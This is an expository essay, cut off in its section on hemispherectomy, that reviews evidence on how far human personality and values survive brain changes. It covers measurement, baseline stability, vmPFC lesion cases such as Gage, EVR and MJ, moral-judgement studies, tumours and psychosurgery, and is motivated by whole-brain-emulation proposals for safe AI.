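# How Robust Human Personality Is to Changes in the Brain, and What Research Would Tell Us

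## What it means for personality to survive a change in the brain

Injury, surgery, disease, electrical stimulation and drugs all change the brain, on which personality depends, but how much a person's character changes is not simply related to how much tissue is affected. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these patients remain recognisably themselves. A much smaller lesion in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes (the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC) can make a dependable adult unreliable while leaving their intelligence nearly intact. Prescription drugs can also change character. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that mimic dopamine, and many stop when they come off them.

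Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would mean scanning a brain and running a computer model of it that is detailed enough to behave as the original would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Some proposals for safe advanced AI would nonetheless emulate a person with acceptable values and then raise the copy's abilities. Each enhancement would change the emulated brain, so these proposals depend on knowing which changes leave a person's values in place.

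### Traits, values, mood and ability

A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how someone thinks, feels and acts. Most research places people on five broad scales called the Big Five (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Many researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. The Big Five don't cover everything, and a rival scheme with six scales, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility, which is arguably closer to what people usually mean by good character.

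Values are what a person cares about and treats as a reason for action, including moral commitments. A highly conscientious person can run a hospice or a fraud, and their answers to a questionnaire about punctuality and tidiness won't show which.

Mood is a passing state, and it differs from a trait partly in time frame. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025), participants in a training study rated how stressed or relaxed they had been over the past week, and separately how well a general description such as "I am someone who is relaxed and handles stress well" fitted them. Ability is what a person can do when trying, such as remembering, reasoning or finding words.

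A person's behaviour can change without a change in what they want or care about. A depressed man may avoid his friends for months and care about them as much as before. Standard personality questionnaires mix the two. The 44-item Big Five Inventory, which *Differential personality change earlier and later in the coronavirus pandemic* used to track US adults, counts "is talkative" towards extraversion and "is a reliable worker" towards conscientiousness. A stroke that takes away fluent speech will lower a patient's extraversion score even if they want company as much as ever. Memory loss will lower the conscientiousness score of someone who still hates letting people down.

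Robustness means how little a person's personality and values change after a brain change of a given kind and size. No single figure can describe it, because the same person's personality might change little after the loss of a large piece of cortex but substantially after a modest dose of a dopamine drug. Values might also be more or less robust than traits. And there is no common unit for the size of a brain change, since surgeons measure removed tissue in cubic centimetres and psychiatrists measure drug doses in milligrams.

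### Average change, individual change and lasting change

The claim that an injury or a treatment "changes personality" conflates three questions: whether people change on average, how much individuals vary around that average, and whether the change lasts.

A group's average score on a trait can change independently of how its members rank on that trait. *Personality Development*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives the example of three children who score 20, 40 and 60 on agreeableness and then 40, 60 and 80 as young adults. Each has gained 20 points, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is a perfect 1.0 because their ranking hasn't changed. Psychologists call this correlation rank-order stability. If the scores had instead gone from 20, 40 and 60 to 60, 40 and 20, the mean would have stayed the same even though two of the three had changed drastically. A drug trial that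 reported only the mean would record no effect in that case, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug would want to know about the individual changes.

To compare shifts across scales, researchers divide each shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people normally differ. A rise of 1 SD takes someone from the middle of the population to about the 84th percentile.

Whether a change lasts is a separate question. A drug that acts only while it is in the bloodstream could produce the same score at week six as one that permanently rewires the brain, and the only way to tell them apart is to stop the drug and keep measuring. Küchler and colleagues followed 165 adults for a year after an eight-week course in handling emotions and social situations, and the gains in emotional stability and extraversion mostly lasted. But that analysis left out the study's control group,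 so the course may not have caused all of the lasting gains.

### How researchers measure it

Most of the evidence on normal personality comes from people rating themselves. Self-ratings are cheap to collect, and the same person can repeat them for decades. But brain damage may impair the insight patients need to rate themselves, and self-ratings also reflect what people expect or hope to find. Küchler and colleagues added an indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test, which infers how strongly people link themselves with a trait from how fast they sort words. Emotional stability and extraversion both rose on the questionnaires, but only extraversion rose on the indirect test, and nobody has shown which result for emotional stability is right.

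The usual remedy is an informant report, a rating by someone who knows the person well. In *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (2026), Oeltjen and Kandler collected self-reports and informant reports on 623 people over four years. Each person had up to three informants, who had known them for more than 20 years on average. The apparent effects of events such as a new job or a divorce varied with who did the rating. Such designs are rare. Oeltjen and Kandler point out that all 89 samples in an earlier meta-analysis, Bühler, Orth and colleagues' *Life Events and Personality Change* (2024), used only self-reports.

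After an accident, informants must describe the person's earlier personality from memory, knowing what happened next, because nobody asked them to rate it beforehand. A grieving spouse may idealise the person as they were before, and a spouse who has heard that frontal injuries change people may look for changes. Informants can rate personality before planned surgery or a new prescription, which is one reason to trust findings from those cases more than findings from accidents.

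Value surveys have people rate how much they care about aims such as security, tradition or helping others. They measure something the Big Five leaves out, but a patient who lies at home can still endorse honesty on the survey. Behavioural tasks don't depend on insight, because they have people act, for example by splitting a sum of money with a stranger or choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. However, the tasks are short and artificial, and a patient who has lost track of the rules can look selfish or reckless for reasons unrelated to values.

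Case reports favour change, because doctors write up the patient whose personality changes dramatically and not the patients who stay the same. Some formal studies also have designs that cannot detect change. Lo Buono, Noto and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Personality Trait in Subacute Post-Stroke Patients*, gave two self-report questionnaires to 20 people within three months of a first stroke. They found that scores for negative emotion on one correlated with anxious and dependent patterns on the other, and concluded that personality had changed. But they had no ratings from before the stroke and no comparison group, so the patients may have been anxious all along, or anxious because they had just had a stroke. Studies that follow people over time also lose participants. Of the 2,405 people who joined the first wave of the project behind Oeltjen and Kandler's study, only the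 623 with data from all three waves were analysed. Patients whose lives are most disrupted are probably the most likely to drop out.

### How much people change anyway

To judge how much a lesion or drug changes personality, we need a baseline for how much personality changes without one. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 3,217 test-retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. Over a gap of 6.7 years, rank-order stability was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and around 0.74 between 50 and 70. Stability was lower over longer gaps. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022), which used newer studies of 178,503 people, found an earlier plateau, with little further rise after age 25. It also found that narrow traits and maladaptive ones are less stable than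 broad traits. This complicates research on brain damage, where clinicians often care most about traits that are both narrow and maladaptive, such as impulsivity or callousness.

In *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, Breit et al. (2024) put the stability of cognitive ability at 0.76 over five years for 20-year-olds. Even allowing for the shorter gap, young adults seem to keep their rank in ability better than in personality. Large disturbances in people's lives change personality rankings surprisingly little. In the pandemic study of US adults, the correlations between first and last assessments ranged from 0.65 for agreeableness to 0.78 for extraversion, much as in ordinary times. Bühler and colleagues found reliable but small effects of life events, and when Oeltjen and Kandler compared four reviews of that literature, no effect appeared in all four.

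On average, personality changes slowly. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight panel studies from four countries, with 166,971 people. Between the ages of 15 and 90, extraversion fell by 0.78 SD, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. The typical change in any one year was about 0.02 SD. The importance of religion, the only item in their data that comes close to a value, changed less over a lifetime than any of the other 31 variables, counting both rises and falls. Because this is a single item, it is only weak evidence that values are more stable than traits.

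Some critics doubt that ageing causes even this much change. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the German panel, the largest of the eight, shows differences between generations and changes across historical periods, but no effect of ageing in adults. Wright and colleagues fitted models meant to separate the effects of ageing, generation and period, but such models need assumptions that a critic can reject. The dispute hardly matters for judging a brain intervention, because background change of 0.02 SD a year, whatever its cause, is far too slow to explain a shift over a few months.

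Treatment changes personality much faster than ageing does. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) covered 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatment, and found an average change of 0.37 SD over about 24 weeks. That is nearly as large as the net fall in neuroticism between ages 15 and 90. Emotional stability changed the most, followed by extraversion. Among patients, those with anxiety disorders changed the most and those in treatment for substance use the least, while the type of therapy made little difference. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, the review's results showed that most of the change came in the first weeks, after which it levelled off.

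The speed of these gains suggests a lift in mood rather than a change in personality. People who come out of a spell of anxiety or depression will describe themselves as calmer and more sociable, and some of them may have only returned to how they were before they fell ill. But Roberts and colleagues found that the gains persisted in follow-ups after treatment ended, and that they appeared in true experiments as well as in before-and-after comparisons.

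*What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies, with 2,094 people in total, of online programmes for closing the gap between one's current and ideal personality. Participants changed in the direction they hoped for, but people on the waiting list changed by about as much. The researchers suspect that the recruitment pitch attracted people who were ready to report improvement and told them what to expect. Because these were volunteers on a self-help programme, the finding doesn't apply directly to psychotherapy for an anxiety disorder, but it does apply to any trial of a drug or an implant in which patients know what they are getting and rate themselves. Talking to a therapist produces a shift of about 0.4 SD in emotional stability over six months, and without a control group, some or all of a shift that size could be due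 to expectation.

### When one person's score has really changed

Everything above concerns groups, and much of the evidence on brain damage concerns single patients. Jacobson and Truax (1991) proposed the standard test for an individual in *Clinical Significance*, a paper on psychotherapy research. Their reliable change index compares a person's shift with the shift that measurement error alone would produce. Take a scale with an SD of 10 points and a test-retest reliability of 0.80, meaning that scores correlate at 0.80 when people take the test twice with no real change in between. The calculation, following the formulas in *suddengains*, a paper on software for therapy data, has three steps:

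1. The standard error of a single score is SD × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.20 = 4.47 points.
2. A difference between two scores contains two such errors, so its standard error is √(2 × 4.47²) = 6.32 points.
3. Error alone keeps 95% of differences within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and 1.96 × 6.32 = 12.4 points.

A single patient's score has to change by about 12.4 points, or 1.24 SD, before the change exceeds measurement error at the 95% level. The average effect of therapy would be 3.7 points on this scale, less than a third of that change. Measurement errors average out across a group, so with 20 patients a mean change of about 2.8 points is enough.

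The threshold depends heavily on the questionnaire's reliability. With a reliability of 0.90, it drops to 8.8 points. The short Big Five scales in the panels that Wright and colleagues analysed have internal consistencies (a common stand-in for reliability) of 0.64 to 0.71. At those values, the threshold would be between 15 and 17 points.

When years separate the two tests, the comparison must allow for ordinary personality change as well as measurement error. If the spread of scores stays the same, individual changes have a standard deviation of SD × √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the rank-order stability. Roberts and DelVecchio's figure of 0.74 for people aged 50 to 70 gives 7.2 points, and their 0.64 at age 30 gives 8.5. After 6.7 years, an older patient would have to shift by about 14 points, and a 30-year-old by nearly 17, to stand out from people who have had no brain injury or surgery.

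Out of 200 patients who haven't changed, about ten will cross the 12.4-point threshold by chance, and those ten are the most likely to become case reports. The threshold also misses real changes, a mistake that gets less attention. If a patient's true score falls by 10 points, which is one standard deviation on such a scale, the measured fall will exceed 12.4 points only about 35% of the time, because error scatters it around 10 with a standard deviation of 6.32. Otherwise, the patient will be recorded as having "no reliable change."

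## Damage to the frontal lobes, by accident and by surgery

### Phineas Gage

In September 1848, an explosion drove an iron tamping bar through the head of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont. The bar entered his left cheek, passed through the front of his brain and came out of the top of his skull. Within months he could walk, talk and hear normally, though he had lost the sight of his left eye. In the classic account, as given in *The neurobiology of moral sense* (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013), a serious and efficient worker had become insolent and foul-mouthed, he kept making plans and dropping them, and his former employers refused to have him back.

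Nearly all of this comes from John Harlow, the doctor who treated Gage. Harlow's first report, in 1848, dealt mainly with the wound. He published his short description of the change in Gage's character only in 1868, eight years after Gage's death. Harlow had no psychological tests to give, but his notes include some evidence about Gage's memory. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) mention in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* that two weeks after the accident, Gage recognised his mother and uncle and remembered several people who had visited him.

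The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan traced what Gage did next in *An Odd Kind of Fame* (2000) and later papers. Gage worked in a livery stable in New Hampshire and then, from 1852, drove stagecoaches in Chile for about seven years, until his health failed. He had to start early, manage a team of horses on rough roads, and deal with passengers in a foreign country. A doctor who knew him there saw no mental impairment. Macmillan thinks Gage recovered socially, perhaps because the work gave each day a fixed structure. The Chilean evidence is thin too, and it doesn't contradict what Harlow saw in the first months. But it is hard to reconcile with permanent ruin, since a man who couldn't keep to any plan would not have lasted long as a coach driver.

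### EVR and MJ

Researchers have brain scans and test scores for modern patients such as EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985). At 35 he had surgery for a large meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain, and was left with damage to the lower and inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes him before the operation as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Afterwards he went bankrupt in a business venture that others had warned him against, lost a series of jobs, divorced twice and could take hours to decide where to eat.

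His intelligence stayed well above average. Saver and Damasio (1991) later gave him hypothetical social and moral problems, and he answered them at least as well as healthy people did. He still knew what a sensible or decent person would do, so the surgery had taken away something other than this knowledge.

*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes a 59-year-old man, MJ, with a similar injury and a much milder outcome. Twenty-nine years earlier, he had fallen onto railings when someone attacked him from behind, and he had spent two weeks in a coma. His scans show damage only to the vmPFC and the neighbouring frontal pole, on both sides. He went back to a fairly demanding job and kept it without difficulty, though acquaintances noticed that he sometimes hugged people he didn't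 know.

MJ went to the researchers' clinic only because a new partner urged him to. He can lose his temper for up to an hour over very little, and when his partner explains how upsetting this was, he wonders what the fuss was about. His empathy seems reduced. Like EVR, he can be slow to decide, and may need more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, but his mood and motivation are normal. EVR's career and marriage collapsed after damage to roughly the same region, while MJ stayed employed for decades. The difference may be due to the exact extent of the damage or to the two men's circumstances, but two cases are too few to tell.

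### Ratings by families

To find out how typical such patients are, researchers at the University of Iowa developed a questionnaire for relatives, described in its manual, *Iowa Scales of Personality Change* (Barrash, 2024). A spouse or family member rates 30 characteristics, such as irritability and lack of planning, on seven-point scales with examples of behaviour at each level. They rate each characteristic twice, once for the patient's adult life before the injury and once for how the patient is now. Brain damage shouldn't alter four of the 30, including vanity and frugality, so a large reported change on these casts doubt on the informant's reliability. Different raters agree well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.96. The main weakness is that relatives make the "before" rating from memory, after the injury.

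Barrash, Tranel and Anderson (2000), in *Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region*, compared seven patients with vmPFC damage on both sides with 14 who had other prefrontal damage and 36 who had damage outside the prefrontal cortex. All seven had developed the same broad syndrome. Their emotions were generally dulled but poorly controlled when they flared up, they made bad decisions, especially about people, they didn't follow through on goals, and they had strikingly little insight into these problems. The seven also had higher rates of apathy, irritability, indecisiveness and socially inappropriate behaviour, among other problems, than the 36 patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex.

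*Dimensions of personality disturbance after focal brain damage* (Barrash, Asp and colleagues, 2011) compared 28 patients with vmPFC damage to 96 with damage elsewhere in the brain. The vmPFC group had more disturbed social behaviour and more trouble with planning and decisions, but was not significantly more irascible. The two groups were about equally distressed, so general unhappiness about having a brain injury can't explain the social changes.

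By 2021 the Iowa group had scans and ratings for 182 patients, 46 of them with vmPFC damage. In *Lesions in different prefrontal sectors are associated with different types of acquired personality disturbances*, Barrash, Bruss and colleagues (2021) tested how well the site of a lesion predicts the type of change, using preregistered hypotheses. Emotional and social disturbance, which includes impatience, insensitivity and inappropriate behaviour, was most closely associated with vmPFC damage, but the relationship was weak. Gender alone accounted for 4.1% of the variation between patients, with men more disturbed than women. Adding the extent of vmPFC damage raised this to 8.7%.

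A moderate effect produces such a small percentage here because only a quarter of the patients had vmPFC damage. If the damage were all-or-nothing, the extra 4.6 percentage points would correspond to a gap of about half a standard deviation between the 46 patients with that damage and the rest. This gap is somewhat larger than the average change from therapy and far smaller than the change in EVR. All seven patients in the 2000 study changed, probably because their damage was on both sides, whereas the later sample included many one-sided and partial lesions.

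The links between other sites and other kinds of change were weak too. Damage to the outer surface of both frontal lobes (the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex) accounted for 5.2% of the variation in trouble with planning and persistence. Damage to the upper inner surface accounted for 2.3% of the variation in blunted emotion. Distress had no link to any prefrontal site. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, a 2026 meta-analysis, similarly found only poor evidence linking particular lesion sites to particular changes after head injury.

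### Patients who don't change

Many patients with frontal damage keep their personality largely intact. Barrash, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Acquired Personality Disturbances After Meningioma Resection Are Strongly Associated With Impaired Quality of Life*, studied 38 people an average of 3.8 years after surgery for the kind of tumour EVR had. They counted personality as disturbed if at least two of four areas were affected (planning, social behaviour, control of emotion, and blunted emotion), and 14 patients met this criterion. Since 18 of the 38 had vmPFC lesions, at least four patients with such lesions did not meet it. A neuropsychologist who rated daily functioning blind judged 12 of the 18 to be impaired and six to be functioning normally. Of the 20 patients with lesions elsewhere, two were judged impaired.

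Studies of less selective damage also find large unaffected groups. Barrash, Stuss and colleagues (2018), in *"Frontal lobe syndrome"?*, cite a 1970 survey of 261 people who had survived bleeding around the brain, 41% of whom had personality disturbances. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai* covers 1,027 head-injury cases. It reports that 52.7% of those with frontal or temporal damage were diagnosed with a personality disorder, compared with 11.0% of those without such damage. Because these were forensic assessments, the sample probably over-represents people whose injuries had led to disputes or trouble. Even so, nearly half of those with frontal or temporal damage were not diagnosed with a personality disorder.

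A few patients improve after frontal damage, and a change for the better counts against robustness just as a change for the worse does. King, Manzel and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event*, linked improvement to damage at the frontal pole and the front of the dorsolateral cortex, and to what the person was like beforehand. Someone whose relatives rate them as anxious or difficult before the injury has more room to improve. The Iowa studies of disturbance can't detect these improvements because they score only how much patients have worsened.

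The choice of questionnaire also affects how many patients seem unchanged. The review *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* reports that patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets and overlaps the vmPFC, scored high on a questionnaire about disinhibited and uncooperative behaviour. On the Big Five they were less open to experience, but the reviewer found no special link between the region and extraversion, neuroticism or conscientiousness. A study that used only the Big Five could have missed much of what the patients' families noticed.

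### A contrast with memory loss

The vmPFC pattern would tell us little about the region if any serious brain damage produced it. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, had relatives complete the Iowa Scales for five men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, to form and recall detailed memories. The researchers compared the results with the published scores of the seven vmPFC patients from 2000.

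The vmPFC patients had become much more irritable (an average change of 2.1 points, against 0.2 in the hippocampal patients) and showed more inappropriate emotion (2.3 against 0.8). The men with hippocampal damage had instead become easily overwhelmed (2.4 points, against 0.6 in the vmPFC patients). The groups didn't differ reliably on most other characteristics, including insensitivity and impulsivity. But with groups of five and seven patients and two dozen comparisons, the analysis could easily have missed real differences. The two studies had also measured change on different scales.

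Some of the overlap may be superficial. Both groups lacked initiative, but McCormick and colleagues point out that a man with amnesia may do nothing because he has forgotten what he meant to do, while a vmPFC patient may remember but lack the motivation to act. A relative who sees only their behavior would give both the same rating. The same problem arises when a stroke patient's lost speech looks like lost sociability, so even a good informant report can't establish that someone's values have changed.

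### Moral judgement

Moral dilemmas offer a more direct test. In a sacrificial dilemma, the only way to save several people is to kill one. For example, a crippled submarine doesn't have enough oxygen for everyone, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured sailor who will die anyway. Researchers call the answer utilitarian when a person approves the killing because it saves more lives, and deontological when the person rejects it because killing is wrong.

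Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 scenarios to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides. The patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others more often than the comparison groups did, but answered much like them when the harm was less personal. The patients hadn't become indifferent to harm in general, since they still rejected selfish, cruel acts such as leaving a badly injured hiker by the roadside to protect a car's leather seats.

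One explanation is that most people feel an immediate aversion to killing with their own hands, which makes them less willing to do it even to save more lives, and that vmPFC damage removes this aversion. Measurements of sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, support this. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more in response to a dilemma are less likely to endorse the harm, and cites an experiment in which vmPFC patients showed no such response before endorsing it.

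The way the same six patients played the ultimatum game, though, makes a simple loss of emotion look doubtful. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that Koenigs's patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, giving up money apparently out of anger. The review also notes that the game had real stakes and the dilemmas did not. Nobody knows whether a patient who approves of shooting the sailor on a questionnaire would do it. EVR's history is a reason for caution, because his good answers to hypothetical problems did not predict how he would live.

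The patients with hippocampal damage showed the opposite pattern. McCormick and colleagues found that these patients approved of 34% of the sacrifices, against 65% for matched healthy men, and said they were going by gut feeling. Their skin responses were stronger than the controls' throughout. In Koenigs's earlier study, vmPFC patients approved of 70.5%, which is clearly above the rate for the hippocampal patients but barely above the rate for McCormick's healthy men. The claim that vmPFC damage makes people more utilitarian therefore depends on Koenigs's own comparison groups. Approval rates can evidently vary a lot between small samples of healthy people.

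### Better bets

Losing an emotional signal could sometimes help. Manohar and colleagues gave a gambling game to MJ, to 16 people with damage to the inner frontal lobe on one side, and to 33 healthy people. On each turn, a player chose one of two colours and how much to bet on it. Each colour had either a 30% or a 70% chance of winning, independently of the other, and the odds changed every 12 turns or so. The best strategy was to bet high when the chosen colour had been winning, however often the other colour had won.

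Healthy players didn't quite do this. Their bets drifted towards their previous bet, and they bet less when the colour they had rejected also looked good. Both biases were weaker in the patients with one-sided damage, but they also bet more overall and won no more money than the healthy group. MJ was less swayed by his previous bet and more responsive to the odds. He won £114, more than anyone else, while the healthy players averaged about £14. He picked the winning colour only slightly more often than they did, and his advantage came from betting high at the right times.

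One patient's top score among 50 players could be partly due to luck or to a talent he had before the injury. Still, the result fits the idea that the vmPFC brings recent history and context into a choice, which was a hindrance in this game but is presumably useful when choosing a business partner. That idea would also fit MJ's trouble with menus, where there are no odds to learn and the choice depends only on preference.

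### Willingness to empathise

Accounts of Gage and EVR suggest that both men had stopped caring about others. In 2026, Scheffer and colleagues tested part of this by separating the ability to empathise from the willingness to try. Earlier work had shown that patients with vmPFC damage are poor at recognising emotions in faces and voices. In a plan they registered while already collecting data, the researchers predicted that these patients would also avoid empathy when given the choice.

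One study compared 13 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), 13 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people. On each of 40 turns, participants chose between two decks of cards before seeing a photograph of a child refugee. If they chose one deck, they had to focus on what the child was feeling, and if they chose the other, they had to describe the child's appearance. The vmPFC patients chose the feelings deck 47% of the time, the other patients 44% and the healthy group 37%. In a second task, participants chose whether to judge their own reaction to a picture or another person's, and all three groups chose the other person's about a third of the time.

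So the prediction failed, and if anything the vmPFC patients showed the opposite tendency on the first task. Groups this small would usually miss a difference of less than about 1 SD, so a moderate loss of motivation remains possible. The task also let people choose to empathise on every turn without giving anything up, which is rare in daily life. In an earlier experiment that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants overheard a stranger talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that stranger. Other people gave more to a partner who was suffering, but vmPFC patients did not. On this evidence, a patient may be willing to consider someone's feelings when prompted and still fail to act on them unprompted. A family would reasonably call that callousness, but it is different from deciding that other people don't matter.

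### Damage in childhood

A child who injures the vmPFC may still have much to learn about how to treat people, which an adult would already have learned. Bahia, Takada and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, describe a Brazilian man whose case resembles Gage's. When he was nine, he jammed an iron bar into the pulley of a running sawmill, and the bar spun back and broke open his skull. The injury damaged the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and much of the right dorsolateral cortex. He had been well-mannered and an excellent student, but after the injury he became disobedient and quarrelsome.

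As an adult he had an IQ of 109 and could recite long passages of the Bible. But he held only menial jobs, punched his teenage son in front of the boy's friends for little reason, and told women he was a widower, then gave them his home phone number. Yet he felt guilty and had suicidal thoughts after hitting his son, and he avoided apologising to friends he had attacked because he feared a rebuke would set him off again. His doctors concluded that the damage had impaired his impulse control much more than his moral understanding. They suggested that the surviving left side may have protected this understanding, and that by nine he had already learned most social rules.

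Most reported cases of childhood damage happened at four or younger, and Bahia and colleagues say these tend to turn out worse. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* reports on people whose vmPFC was damaged before they were 18. The researchers concluded that children need the region to develop a morality that goes beyond self-interest. Koenigs's patients, who had grown up with an intact vmPFC, still rejected harming others for selfish reasons. If both findings hold up, the vmPFC matters more for acquiring values than for keeping them, and the same lesion would do more moral damage in childhood than in adulthood.

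### Tumours, crime and the base rate

A tumour that grows, shrinks under treatment and grows back is something like an experiment on one person. *Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (Burns and Swerdlow, 2003) describes the best-known example. A 40-year-old schoolteacher began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He knew this was wrong and tried to hide it. A court convicted him, and the evening before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache. Doctors found a large tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex. After surgeons removed it, the urges faded, and he completed a treatment programme and eventually went home. Some months later his headaches returned, and he had secretly gone back to pornography. The tumour had regrown, and a second operation again ended the behaviour.

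The repetition makes coincidence unlikely. But the tumour may not have created the desire. He had a long-standing interest in pornography, and the tumour may have weakened his restraint over an attraction he had never acted on. Removing a tumour also doesn't usually restore function. Abel, Manzel and colleagues, in *The cognitive and behavioral effects of meningioma lesions involving the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found that patients' daily functioning declined after surgery, most of all when the tumour involved the vmPFC. The difference is probably that pressure from a tumour can disable tissue without destroying it.

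Darby and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, collected 17 published cases in which the timing linked offending to a brain lesion. The lesions were in different places, many outside the vmPFC, so the researchers used lesion network mapping, which looks for a shared circuit instead of a shared site. They traced each lesion onto a standard brain and used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find every region whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the lesion site. Then they looked for regions that appeared in every patient's map. All 17 lesions belonged to one network, which overlaps with areas that brain-imaging studies associate with moral judgement and understanding other people's minds. A second set of 23 less certain cases gave a similar result.

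The method explains how damage in different places could have similar effects. It doesn't show how likely the effect is, because the researchers started from people who had offended. Suppose 1,000 people have lesions in this network and 20 of them commit a crime as a result. A study of those 20 would find the network damaged in every one, even though the same damage didn't lead the other 980 to crime. Darby and colleagues accept that most people with such lesions don't become criminals. It is also difficult to date the damage. *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas* (2026) points out that a slow-growing frontal tumour can alter behaviour for a long time before anyone detects it.

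To learn how often frontal damage changes personality, researchers have to select people by their injury. Grafman and colleagues (1996) asked relatives and friends about American veterans with penetrating head wounds from Vietnam. Veterans with damage to the lower middle frontal lobes scored higher for aggression than those with other wounds or none, and the total size of the wound made no difference. Most of the aggression was verbal rather than physical.

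### Lobotomy and its descendants

Surgeons have also damaged the frontal lobes deliberately. In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating psychiatric patients by destroying white matter, the nerve fibres beneath the cortex, in both frontal lobes. Walter Freeman and James Watts developed this into the American lobotomy, in which the surgeon swept a blade through the connections between the prefrontal cortex and deeper structures such as the thalamus. Freeman later went in through the eye sockets with an instrument modelled on an ice pick. The surgeon couldn't see what he was cutting, so the damage varied greatly between patients.

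In the largest British follow-up, Tooth and Newton (1961) reviewed over 10,000 operations in England and Wales. They classed 41% of patients as recovered or greatly improved and 25% as unchanged, and 4% had died. But "improved" often meant calmer and fit to leave hospital, and a patient who had lost all initiative could count as improved. The Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander interviewed patients' relatives, and some told him that the person who came home was no longer the one they had known, even when the symptoms had gone.

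Later surgeons made much smaller lesions, mostly for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that no other treatment had helped. In a cingulotomy, they destroy a small volume of the anterior cingulate cortex and its connecting nerve fibers, on the inner surface of each frontal lobe. Dougherty and colleagues (2002) followed 44 OCD patients after cingulotomy and found that 32% responded and another 14% responded partly, with few lasting side effects. The operation may still do subtle harm. Cohen and colleagues (1999) found that people who had it for chronic pain produced less of their own accord on open-ended tasks, although most of their other abilities were intact.

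Capsulotomy cuts some of the same connections as lobotomy, but in a small, planned spot. It interrupts the fibres between the frontal lobes and the thalamus where they run together in a narrow band called the anterior limb of the internal capsule. Mindus and Nyman (1991) gave personality questionnaires to 24 patients before capsulotomy and a year later. The patients had become less prone to anxiety and closer to the normal range, with no general rise in impulsiveness. The patients, whose illness had eased, rated themselves, so the questionnaires would have missed changes they didn't notice.

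Rück and colleagues (2008), in *Capsulotomy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, looked for those changes in 25 patients, on average nearly 11 years after surgery. Twelve still had substantially less severe OCD than before surgery. But ten had significant problems with planning, apathy or disinhibition, and six of those ten had received high doses of radiation or more than one operation. Only three of the 25 were free of both OCD and side effects. Scans of 11 patients suggested that smaller lesions would relieve the OCD at least as well and do less harm to personality. Some surgical teams have since adopted deep brain stimulation (DBS) at similar sites, partly because they can turn it down or off.

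## Removing or disconnecting half the brain

Capsulotomy can impair planning and restraint even though it destroys very little tissue. Hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere, seems to do less harm to character. It is the strongest evidence that personality can survive a huge loss of brain tissue, although its patients are unusual in ways that weaken the conclusion.

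### The operation and its effect on ability

Surgeons perform hemispherectomy for severe epilepsy that starts in one hemisphere and doesn't respond to drugs. The usual causes are Rasmussen's encephalitis (a rare inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere), a stroke around the time of birth, and cortical dysplasia (abnormal formation of parts of the cortex). In an anatomical hemispherectomy, the surgeon removes the cortex on one side, often with the structures beneath it. In a functional hemispherectomy, the surgeon removes less and disconnects the remaining tissue on that side from the rest of the brain, but the tissue stays alive. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients whose isolated right hemispheres still had organised networks of activity, although blood flow to those hemispheres was reduced.

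Most patients are children, because a young brain can shift more functions to the remaining side. They end up with a weak arm and leg on the side opposite the surgery and lose half their visual field.

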